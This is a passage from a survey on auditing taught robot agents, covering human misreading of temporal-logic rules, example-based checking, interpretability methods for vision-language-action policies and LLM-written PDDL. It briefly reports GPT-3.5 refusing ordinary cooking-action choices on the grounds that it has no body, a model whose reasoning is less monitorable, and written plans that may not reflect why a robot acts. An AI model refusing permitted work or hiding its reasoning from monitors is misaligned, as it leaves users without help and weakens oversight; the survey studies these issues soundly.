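Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. They read rules in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to LTL. For example, G[0, 10] (distance > 2) means that the distance stays above 2 for the next ten time units.

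Each participant judged 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each position came with rules for the blue team's plans, and the participant decided whether all plans that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them. Participants first answered practice questions with feedback, and they earned more money for each correct answer.

On average, participants got 45% right. Half the sets of rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve the rules they saw, including most of those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. An auditor with that habit would have approved the burner domain after seeing the pan go on first.

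The rules appeared as formulas, indented English translations or decision trees. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, although people preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with accuracy (0.28), but the 13 people who had it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

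The experiment is strong evidence against asking people to approve a formula. It is weaker evidence about whether they understood the rules, because the task also required them to imagine every plan the rules allowed. A model checker checks those plans better than any person, as with lift-pan. But it can't check whether a rule matches what the user wanted, so a person still has to read the rule correctly.

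### Typical misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied more directly how people read formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody else in the audience seemed to notice. They later tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated short formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula.

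| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Reading a logical form is easier than writing one, which helps a taught agent because the parser writes the form and the person only has to read it. But the formulas tested were much shorter than most real specifications, and people with experience still misread about one in seven.

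One frequent mistake was to add or drop an "always". Suppose the robot had stored the user's rule as lit → covered, without the G. This formula applies only to the first state, though most people would read it as "whenever the burner is lit, something is on it". The burner is off at the start, so the formula is true however the plan continues, and the plan that lights a bare burner passes.

Students also misread "until". Many, including 9 of the 11 in the 2022 group, thought that x U y could be true even if y never happened. Others thought that x had to stop when y began. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". An English speaker expects the motor to stop on arrival, but the formula *on U destination* allows it to keep running.

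A follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included specialists in temporal logic for AI at a 2023 symposium. About 20% of the specialists' descriptions of formulas were wrong. Students got 48% wrong after only reading a textbook chapter, and 39% wrong on a harder set after a lecture.

Training is one remedy. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an online tutor that identifies a learner's misunderstanding and chooses exercises to suit it. This makes sense for a professional auditor, but a family with a kitchen robot is unlikely to take the course.

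### Judging examples instead of formulas

A person who can't read a formula can often say whether a sequence of events is acceptable. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, describes a tool called PICK that uses this ability. PICK starts with several candidate formulas for the same English sentence and computes concrete examples for which the formulas give different results. The user then accepts or rejects each example.

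Take the sentence "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", with r for "red is on". Two candidates are

A: r ∧ F(G ¬r)

B: ¬r U (r ∧ X(G ¬r))

Few people could choose between A and B just by reading them, but examples make the difference clear. If the light is on for two time steps and then off for good, A is true and B is false. If it is off for one step, on for the next and then off for good, A is false and B is true. Anyone who understands the English sentence will reject the first sequence and accept the second, and so will choose B.

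PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it, so one slip doesn't decide the result. If no candidate survives, it tells the user, who then knows that either all the candidates were wrong or the answers were inconsistent. In the LTL study, people with essentially no knowledge of the logic did as well as people trained in it. They needed a median of 8 judgements to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine.

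That is too many to repeat for every rule in a large collection. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by picking examples that each eliminate about half the remaining candidates. With 16 candidates, a user needs about four judgements, whereas comparing candidates in pairs can take 15. The method also splits a requirement into parts so that each example involves fewer variables. For requirements with more than ten candidates, this cut validation effort by a factor of 2.5 on average.

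Their system also uses a restricted form of English in which each phrase has one fixed meaning, which makes the translation exact. "Upon limit" triggers a response the first time the limit is exceeded, and "whenever limit" triggers one every time it is exceeded. A reader who doesn't know this convention could easily think the two phrases mean the same thing. Without an example, readers can therefore misread plain language, just as they can misread the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes adding timeline drawings of the formula and short explanations that link each part of it to the words it came from.

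All of these methods depend on the right candidate being on the list. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, consider every formula up to a certain size, in some cases 5.1 million of them, instead of relying on a short list. In their example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The program found this rule after 16 judgements when given a hint that objects should be delivered after pickup, and after 20 without the hint. An auditor could use the same procedure to check a rule that an agent has already stored, by asking for the examples that distinguish it from the most similar candidates.

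But Roy and Huang's teacher was a program that judged every example correctly. A person who mislabels one example can eliminate the right formula. *CEDAR* (2026), a system that learns rules for a Minecraft agent from counterexamples given by people, has the same weakness, and one of its developers supplied all of its counterexamples.

An agent can also behave well on examples after learning a wrong rule. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), people taught a robot to set a table, and it made no mistakes in any of the test runs. Yet the median similarity between what it had learned and the true formula was 0.83 out of 1. An auditor would have found nothing to report by only watching the robot, but with the formula as well, could have looked for a table on which the learned rule and the true one would differ.

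### A towel on the burner

Even a correct proof about the burner is only as reliable as the robot's ability to recognise a bare one. If somebody leaves a tea towel on the burner and the robot's classifier labels the burner *covered*, the precondition for the light action is satisfied, and the robot lights the burner under the towel.

Small errors also add up. If an agent judges the colour of each block correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of judging all ten blocks in a tower correctly (0.95¹⁰).

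Defenders of explicit systems reply that the predicates are separate, so an auditor can test each one. For example, the auditor could show the classifier for *covered* 300 photographs of burners. If it gets all of them right, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, since a classifier with a higher rate would get all 300 right less than 5% of the time. The auditor can also require more certainty where an error is dangerous, for example by letting the robot light the burner only if the probability of *covered* exceeds 0.99. The robot will then sometimes fail to light a burner that has a pan on it.

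Appelgren and Lascarides say that their method should work with any classifier that outputs probabilities, learns step by step and tolerates some wrong labels. An owner could therefore replace a poor colour classifier and keep the rules. This is an advantage, but the 1% figure applies only to burners like those in the photographs. If none of the 300 had a towel on it, the test doesn't cover towels. Appelgren and Lascarides' tests were easier than working in a kitchen, because they generated each block's colour to fit a colour concept and kept all the blocks in full view.

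### A pan that someone else moves

The burner proof assumes that only the robot moves the pan. If the user lifts the pan off while the burner is on, the kitchen enters the state that the proof ruled out. This can happen even when the robot has acted correctly according to its model, because the model doesn't include actions by people.

The first remedy is for the auditor to add an action to the model in which a person can lift the pan at any time, and run the check again. The model checker will then return the sequence place-pan, light, person-lifts-pan. No change to the robot's own actions can prevent this, so the auditor has to settle for a weaker guarantee, such as that whenever the robot finds the burner lit and bare, its next action is to switch it off. This guarantee is more useful to the family than the original proof, because people will sometimes lift a pan off a lit burner.

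The second remedy is to have the robot compare its camera image with the model's prediction after each action and stop if they differ, although the action may already have caused damage.

The explicit model at least lets people discuss its assumptions. Someone who reads the five actions can object that people move pans too. But the reader has to notice something that isn't written there, and the studies of human readers suggest that people are bad at looking for cases that break a rule.

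### Two thousand rules

So far the auditor has had one rule to worry about. A robot that learns one rule a day will have about 2,000 after five and a half years, and an auditor could read them all in an afternoon. Predicting how they combine is another matter. Consider three that Appelgren and Lascarides' agent could learn:

1. Every red block must be on a blue block.
2. Every blue block must be on a green block.
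3. Every green block must be on a red block.

Any two of these rules work together. With the first two, for instance, the robot can build a tower of green, blue and red from the bottom up. With all three, a red block needs a blue block under it, which needs a green one, which needs another red one, and so on without end, so the robot can't use any of these colours. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, and 2,000 rules contain about 1.3 billion groups of three, so nobody will find such a conflict by reading.

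A logic solver can find a conflict among the rules without testing each group separately. Given all the rules at once, it can report that no tower satisfies them and return a small set that conflicts. More generally, an auditor can query a large collection of rules instead of reading it, for example to check whether there is any situation in which the robot would light the burner while nobody is home.

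Such questions can take a lot of computation to answer. A model with 20 independent yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one with 60 has about 10¹⁸. Model checkers reduce the work partly by leaving out facts that don't affect the question. For example, the egg doesn't affect whether the robot lights a bare burner, so the checker could drop it and explore three reachable states instead of five. This works well if the rules fall into separate groups, but poorly if everything in the house depends on everything else.

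A solver also checks only the properties that somebody specifies. To catch unexpected changes, the auditor can keep a fixed set of scenes, have the robot plan for each one after every lesson, and look at the plans that changed. If a new rule about saucepans altered how the robot loads the dishwasher, the auditor would see the change on the day the user taught the rule. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example executions next to the rules, and asking them to choose among several specifications instead of approving one. Their own specifications had 17 to 49 symbols. Neither they nor Greenman and colleagues tested anyone on a collection of thousands of specifications.

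### Testing whether the reader can predict the agent

An agent counts as interpretable only if a reader can predict what it will do. An auditor can measure this directly by giving one group of readers the rules and a set of new scenes, asking what the robot will do in each, and comparing their answers with the robot's actual plans. The scenes should include many in which the robot does something undesirable, because Siu and colleagues' participants did worst on those. A second group should make predictions for the same scenes without seeing the rules. If both groups do equally well, the rules have not helped readers predict the robot any better than common sense would.

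None of these studies ran this test on a taught agent. Their results suggest that a reader would pass the test on a single rule, like the one about the burner, if the display also included the examples that separate it from similar rules and the photographs that *covered* is based on. With the formula alone, many readers would probably fail.

For a large collection of rules, the auditor has to rely on programs for most of the work. The explicit form is still valuable, because a solver needs it as much as a person does. An auditor who has proved that the robot never lights a bare burner can predict that behavior, within the limits of the model and the classifier, without understanding the other 1,999 rules.

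## Examining what a neural policy has learned

An end-to-end policy contains no list of rules for an auditor to read. Suppose the family with the kitchen robot had fine-tuned a VLA to teach the robot never to leave an empty burner on. The fine-tuning would have changed some of the network's weights, but nobody could look up which of them hold the rule, or whether any do. The auditor has to infer what the policy has learned by examining its behaviour, its internal activity or, in some policies, the plans it writes before acting.

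### Changing the instruction

The simplest audit is to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same, and count how often the robot succeeds. The robot should behave the same way if the new wording means the same thing, and differently if it names a different object. An auditor needs both tests because a robot that ignores its instructions will pass the first one.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, under seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera or a rewritten instruction. Rewriting the instruction lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest effect of the seven. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 61.0%, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

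One test of why OpenVLA-OFT coped so well was to give it no instruction at all. Its success rate on a set of tasks about picking up groceries hardly changed. In a second test, the instruction named a different object in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

Fei and colleagues conclude that these models tend to ignore instructions completely. That is too strong as a general claim, since rewording would have no effect on a policy that ignored every word. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that the effect of an empty instruction depends on the scene and the model:

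| Policy | Tasks | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | groceries | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | different goals, same scene | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| π0.5 | groceries | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | different goals, same scene | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | groceries | 89.2% | 0.0% |

In the grocery tasks, the image gives the robot a good clue about what to do. When ten tasks share one scene, the robot needs the instruction to tell which one to do. An auditor should therefore test whether the policy follows instructions in scenes that allow several reasonable tasks, as most kitchens do.

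Even a policy that needs its instruction may use very little of it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 under the normal instruction. The test was small, but "no" and "not" are among the first words a person will use to correct a robot.

Newer policies score higher on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success with rewritten instructions, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for a policy trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. *RoboSeed* also notes that its comparison does not show that the policy understands all language variations. The rewritten instructions describe the same tasks as the originals, so a policy could raise this score by relying less on the words.

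### One word at a time

Some policies have the opposite problem and react strongly to differences that a person would consider unimportant. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, searched for pairs of instructions that differ by one edit but produce very different success rates:

| Policy | Instruction | Success | Changed instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
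| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | the same without "purple" | 8% |

The study ran each instruction 50 times for π0.5 and 72 times for π0. It compared 426 pairs for π0.5 without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so about 21 would pass its significance test by chance. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be accidental, but chance can't explain a fall from 100% to 2%. This version of π0 had even been trained on reworded instructions to make it less sensitive to wording.

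The search also shows that an auditor can easily underestimate a policy. For each task, Watts and Cui had a vision-language model write 16 new phrasings in each of three rounds, tested them in simulation and kept the best. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that mentioned objects missing from its training vocabulary. With the best phrasings, the gap was only 3 points, so much of the apparent lack of skill was due to how the instructions were worded.

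Convoluted instructions lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47% on tasks it had trained on. On other tasks, its success rates with standard, natural and convoluted instructions were 52%, 50% and 48%, which are statistically indistinguishable. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where it has been trained to. If so, an auditor who tests a robot on new tasks could conclude that it is robust to changes in wording when it is ignoring the words.

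They then used a language model to turn the scored phrasings into 10 to 20 readable rules, such as keeping the word "plate" and never replacing it with "dish". Another model used these rules to rewrite each instruction before π0 received it. On 12 tasks not used to write the rules, this raised the success rate for natural and convoluted instructions by a relative 16% to 27%.

The rules are inferred from the policy's behaviour and only partly describe how it responds to the wording of instructions. They also have exceptions. Adding "purple" to the eggplant instruction raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so no fixed rule about colour words fits both. The rules describe one version of the weights, and further fine-tuning could make them wrong.

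Behavioural tests give the most direct evidence of what a robot does, but they cover only the instructions and scenes the auditor tries, and they don't explain the results. Kwon and colleagues could see π0.5 take the wrong "middle bowl", but only someone who already suspected a confusion between the image and the table would know to test for it.

### Looking for a fact with a probe

An auditor can record the policy's activations, the numbers each layer computes from the picture and the instruction. The auditor can then train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a fact from these numbers.

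Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a policy represents the fact on(b3, b2), that the purple block is on the blue one. The auditor runs the policy in a simulator, which knows where every block is, and saves the activation vector h from one layer along with the correct answer. The probe is

P(on(b3, b2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant c but leaves the policy frozen. If w·h + c is 2 for a new scene, the probe gives on(b3, b2) a probability of 0.88. If the probe predicts the fact accurately in scenes it hasn't trained on, the layer contains information about that fact.

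*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) applied this idea to OpenVLA during pick-and-place tasks. The probes recovered the state of the robot's actions and the relations between objects with accuracies above 0.90 in most layers. The researchers had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such pattern.

An auditor should compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of guessing. If the bowl is on the plate in 10% of the recorded moments, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time. The probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the fact. For instance, if the gripper is always open and raised when b3 is on b2, the probe can succeed by detecting the gripper's position.

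Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the policy uses the fact. Imagine a layer with two activations, where h₁ is 1 if b3 is on b2 and 0 otherwise, and h₂ is the distance to the red block. The next layer computes the arm's movement as

0 × h₁ + 3 × h₂

A probe can read h₁ perfectly, but the arm will move the same way whatever h₁ is. The robot will still push the red block into the purple block, even though its policy contains information about the purple block.

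Grant and colleagues found something close to this in real policies. They gave five VLAs several types of instruction, including correct, empty and negated ones. A probe on each model's late layers could identify the instruction type with over 99% accuracy, even on tasks where the type made little difference to what the robot did.

A probe can still be useful if something else acts on its output. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* connected its probes to a symbolic control system that monitors the robot's state during operation. That system can use the information whether or not OpenVLA does. The paper presents this as a foundation for more reliable robots. An auditor could also write ordinary logical rules about the monitored facts, though these would constrain what the monitor does and wouldn't describe how the policy decides.

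### Copying activations between runs

To find out whether a policy uses some information, the auditor has to change it and see what happens. One method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the policy with the correct instruction and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same scene with an altered instruction, such as "right" instead of "left", and measure the error in its actions.
3. Repeat the altered run, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones, and measure the error again.

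If the error is 0.30 with the altered instruction, and replacing one layer's activations lowers it to 0.12, that layer carries information that matters for distinguishing left from right.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applies this method to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments sampled from recordings of ten LIBERO tasks. Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was empty or its directions were reversed. They reacted much less when it named an object that wasn't in the scene, and largely carried on where a person would say the request was impossible.

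Wulff and Cangelosi's finding that synonyms and more general words had little effect can be consistent with the one-word failures that Watts and Cui found, because the two studies measured different things. An average error over thousands of recorded moments can stay small even if a few words cause large errors, and a small error at the moment of grasping can ruin a whole attempt.

Wulff and Cangelosi also note that their measurements compare the robot's actions with the original demonstration, so they can show that the words influence the robot but not that it interprets them correctly. The method is slow because each layer needs a separate run. A faster approximation based on gradients agreed closely with the full method for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so an auditor can't rely on it without checking.

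Grant and colleagues extended patching to whole episodes. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into the network while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of episodes, the robot followed the path of the recorded task. On a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where the robot had picked it up during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position.

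The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the policy learns movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace rather than to objects. At every step, they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that produce the actions, so the current scene had almost no way to affect the movement. Even a policy that tracked objects perfectly would repeat its recorded path under these conditions. Without the overwriting, the same arm went to the object's new position.

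Ordinary tests provide better evidence of position-bound behaviour. Fei and colleagues found that several policies performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target had moved.

### Making a robot slower from the inside

Patching copies a large block of activity but does not show what any part of it means. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for individual parts with a recognisable meaning and used them to change a robot's behaviour, which researchers call steering.

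They worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, which computes a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The activation fᵢ(x) depends on the current input x, while the vector wᵢ is fixed. Each wᵢ has the same format as the vectors that the network converts into words, so researchers can convert it the same way and list its highest-scoring words. In the vision-language model beneath π0, for example, one vector's top words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Häon and colleagues found recognisable themes in these lists about as often after robot training as before it, even though the trained policy outputs only actions.

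To steer the robot, they picked a group of 10 or 20 vectors whose top words relate to slowness and set their activations to a fixed value, such as 10, whatever the input. They did the same with vectors related to speed. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" groups active than with the "slow" ones.

They also tried the method on a real arm with a version of π0, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations that varied in height and speed without labels. Activating "low" produced the lowest paths, and activating "slow" produced the smallest movements. Activating "high" and "fast" made little difference, perhaps because the model's normal movements already counted as high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions while the software recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show how a steered robot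 performs. Adding a word like "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

An auditor can conclude more from steering than from a probe. Turning up the "slow" group changed the commanded speed, and turning up random groups had little effect, so the "slow" group influences speed in these tasks. But this doesn't show that the group contains everything the policy has learned about slowness, or that it affects only speed. Häon and colleagues say that one group can combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks. They expect steering to become a tool for inspecting, auditing and intervening in robot policies, but they have tested it only on simple properties of movement. Nobody has found a group of vectors for a rule like "never light a bare burner", which depends on the situation.

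### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activation vector h as a longer list of features Z, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs h from the list. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives the usual equations:

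Z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = Z W_dec + b_dec

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖Z‖₁

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b. The first term of the loss L penalises a poor reconstruction ĥ, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and β sets the balance between them. Grant and colleagues instead keep the 64 largest features and set the rest to zero. If h has 1,000 numbers and the list of features is eight times as long, the SAE describes each moment with 64 of 8,000 features.

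An SAE learns features without assigned meanings, so a person has to label them afterwards. To do this, Grant and colleagues compare how strongly each feature responds in tasks with and without a given concept. They trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs, labelled features for 79 concepts of motion, objects and space, and put the results in a public tool called Action Atlas.

Some features clearly affect behaviour. Grant and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Aiden Swann and others in which changing SAE features influenced which object a real robot chose when π0.5 received an empty instruction. They also cite *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), in which suppressing features linked to task events lowered the success rates of OpenVLA and π0.5.

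But a feature list is much less dependable than a lexicon. One problem is that an SAE can reproduce almost all the variation in a policy's activations and still lose information the robot needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 actions in a chunk before training the SAE, the reconstruction kept over 95% of the variation, but using it in place of the real activations cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. SAEs that treated each action separately worked much better for π0.5, but the best choice differed between models.

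The effect of switching off one feature is also hard to interpret. Depending on the model, it made no difference in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task that Grant and colleagues tested, probably because several features carry the same concept. If an auditor switches off the feature for "knife" and the robot still picks up knives, the label may be wrong or there may be another feature for knives. In most of the action layers of π0.5, however, at least 40% of these tests cut the success rate by half or more. If the robot stops working altogether without the "knife" feature, the auditor still can't tell whether the feature is about knives.

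The list of SAE features may also be incomplete, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes. An auditor who finds no rule about red blocks in Appelgren and Lascarides' agent knows that the agent has not stored one. But an auditor who finds no SAE feature for bare burners cannot tell whether the policy lacks the concept or the SAE missed it.

### Plans that the robot writes first

Some newer policies produce text as well as actions, and this text is far easier to read than activations. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 so that before it moves, it writes down its whole plan, the steps it has finished, and its next step. They then compared this text with the robot's actions.

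On its training tasks, the policy's text was always correct, and most failures occurred because the arm didn't carry out the plan. Reading only the plans would not have revealed these failures. In one example, the policy generated a plan to pick up the soup, but the gripper took the cream cheese. This mismatch was most common with unfamiliar instructions, objects or backgrounds.

Wu and colleagues use the text to choose better actions without training the policy further. When the policy writes a new step, their system samples several action sequences and simulates the result of each. A vision-language model then selects the one that best matches the written step. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks, and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar behaviours.

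They think a correct plan is the easier part, because a person or another program can often fix a bad one. The check depends on accurately predicting what each action will do. In their experiments, a copy of the simulator made these predictions, but no such copy exists for a real kitchen. The model that selects can also misjudge whether a result fits the text.

Wu and colleagues measure whether the text is "faithful" in the sense that the robot's actions achieve what the text describes. An auditor often wants to know whether the text gives the real reason for the actions, which this measure doesn't show. There is reason to doubt that the text does so here, because Gemini generated the training plans from recorded demonstrations and the researchers checked them by hand. The policy therefore learned to produce text that describes a demonstration well, and it may select its movements partly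 from image cues that the text omits.

An auditor could test this by changing a word in the plan, such as "soup" to "butter", and watching where the arm goes. If it still picks up the soup, the text isn't controlling the movement. π0 failed a similar test in Duggan and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi experiment, where it kept to its old routine despite a correct plan.

General models that control robots also write text, which their developers check for bad intentions as well as mistakes. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less monitorable, meaning that reading it is a less effective way to detect problems.

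### How many burners to test

The auditor of the family's VLA will get the most useful evidence from ordinary trials with the burner, using many phrasings and including scenes where the pan is missing. As with the 300 photographs of burners, 300 trials without a failure would only put the error rate below about 1%, and a family that cooks every day would probably want a lower rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one minute each, these would take about three weeks of continuous running, and the result would apply only to kitchens and requests like those in the trials.

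A model checker needed five states to prove the same rule for the explicit planner. None of the methods for neural policies can yet prove that a VLA will always follow a rule, or that it hasn't also learned a harmful one. They sample its behaviour or reveal parts of its internal activity, and nobody knows how much they leave out. None of these studies tested whether people could use a policy's probes, features or written plans to predict its behaviour in new scenes, so there is no evidence yet that these make a VLA interpretable in that sense.

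If the family later fine-tunes the robot to fold napkins, the shared weights change. The earlier trials tested a policy the robot no longer uses, so the auditor would have to repeat at least some of them. A probe for bare burners might also stop working, because it was fitted to the old activations. A separate sensor that cuts the gas when the burner is empty would keep working, since it doesn't depend on the policy.

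## Systems that use neural networks to write or execute logical forms

A builder may want readable rules without having to write a lexicon or program every movement by hand. One solution is to keep an explicit plan or procedure and use neural networks to translate the user's words into logical forms, carry out the steps, or both. Which of these jobs the networks do determines which parts of the system a person can still read and correct.

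### A language model instead of a parser

Lawley and MacLellan (2024), in *VAL*, built a task learner in which an ordinary program runs the lesson and calls GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 only for narrow questions about language. When a user types "cook an onion", VAL works through these steps:

1. The language model splits the command into single steps, puts them in order and replaces pronouns with the objects they refer to.
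2. For each step, the model picks a known action with the same meaning or reports that there is none.
3. If there is one, the model fills in its arguments from a list of objects in the scene.
4. If there is none, the program asks "How do I cook an onion?" and treats the answer as a new command, starting again at step 1.
5. When every step has led to known actions, the model names the new action and chooses which arguments should become variables.

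VAL starts with only two actions, moving to an object and pressing the space bar. After the lesson, it stores a procedure roughly like this:

```
cook(x)
  get(x):       moveTo(x), pressSpace
  put(x, pot):  moveTo(pot), pressSpace
  turnOn(pot):  moveTo(pot), pressSpace
```

The variable x lets the user ask for a cooked tomato without another lesson. LIA made the same kind of generalisation by looking for parts of the command that recurred in the steps, whereas VAL uses the language model to do this. If the model fails to replace the onion with a variable, a reader can see *onion* in the procedure where x should be. Once VAL has matched a request to a stored procedure, it runs the steps without the language model.

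The matching itself is harder to inspect. For "get an onion", the model sometimes chose moveTo, which leaves the onion where it is. VAL can catch this by translating the model's choice back into English ("move to the onion") and asking the model whether that means the same as the user's words. This check accepted 79% of the matches that users judged correct and only 1% of those they judged wrong.

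Twelve people taught VAL to make onion soup in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Nine completed every stage, two cooked the soup but never served it, and one completed no stages. Crashes stopped two of the three who didn't finish. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to choose a cooking action on the grounds that it was an AI and had no body. The program responded to these refusals with an automatic scolding, 29 times in total.

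During the study, users confirmed or corrected the model's decisions as it made them. They approved 93% of the splits into steps, 88% of the arguments and 81% of the choices of variables. They approved 82% of the choices of action with GPT-3.5 and 97% with GPT-4. If these errors are independent, VAL would interpret only about 79% of single-step commands correctly without confirmation, even with GPT-4 (0.93 × 0.97 × 0.88). Many users found the confirmations tedious. Ten of the 12 also used an undo button, which returned both the game and VAL's knowledge to their state before the last input. This withdraws a recent lesson more cleanly than anything Appelgren and Lascarides' agent offers.

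All the participants came from university communities and had a lot of programming experience, so the study shows little about other users. Most found the display of VAL's knowledge easy to understand, but several weren't sure what VAL could do with it. One asked VAL to edit a step of its current plan, which this version couldn't do. VAL also stored no preconditions or effects, so a person could read a procedure but a model checker couldn't check it.

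### Valid PDDL with the wrong meaning

Other systems have a language model write planning files. LLM+P, an early example from 2023, translates a request into PDDL and passes the result to a conventional planner, so errors in the translation can lead to a wrong plan.

In the earlier example, "put the red block on the blue block", b1 is red, b2 is blue and the purple block sits on b2. If the language model writes the goal as (on b2 b1) instead of (on b1 b2), the file still has no syntax errors and uses only known predicates. The planner finds a two-step plan that takes the purple block off the blue one and puts the blue block on the red one, and a validator accepts it. Only someone who knows what the user meant can tell that the blocks are in the wrong order.

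The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on the Planetarium benchmark, language models wrote PDDL with correct syntax more than 96% of the time, but with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. These figures probably describe models about two years old, and current ones may do much better. But the survey also notes that a new domain has no correct reference to check the meaning against. A taught agent's domain is new after every lesson.

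Replacing the parser with a language model can also remove a safeguard. When Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser failed, it usually returned nothing, but *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that language models wrote goals even for requests that the domain couldn't express. If a user asks for the heavy block and the domain has no predicate for weight, a language model might write a goal using *large* instead. VAL's prompt reduces this risk by letting the model answer that no known action fits.

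Language models can fix some errors using automatic feedback. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a planner reliably exposes problems such as missing objects and misused predicates. *PDDLCoder* (2026) sends each faulty line back to the language model with its error message. These messages contain no information about what the user wanted, but a second attempt can still bring the output closer to it.

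Kagitha and colleagues measured how much feedback helps Qwen-3 32B, a mid-sized open model, when it writes both the PDDL domain and the problem. With a minimal prompt, 7% of its files for a blocks task led to a correct plan. Adding an explanation of PDDL raised this to 23%, but on a logistics task the same explanation lowered it from 57% to 54%. Several rounds of revision with feedback from a planner and a validator roughly doubled accuracy on the blocks task. The validator needed the correct reference files, but on the logistics task, feedback on syntax errors alone worked as well as the fuller feedback.

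*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) asks a language model to judge whether a PDDL file matches the sentence. The judge is instructed to report real ambiguity, but also to prefer a reading that the planner can execute unless the wording clearly rules it out. This preference keeps the system running, but it could be wrong for a taught agent, because the user may have meant something that the domain doesn't cover yet and would gladly have explained it.

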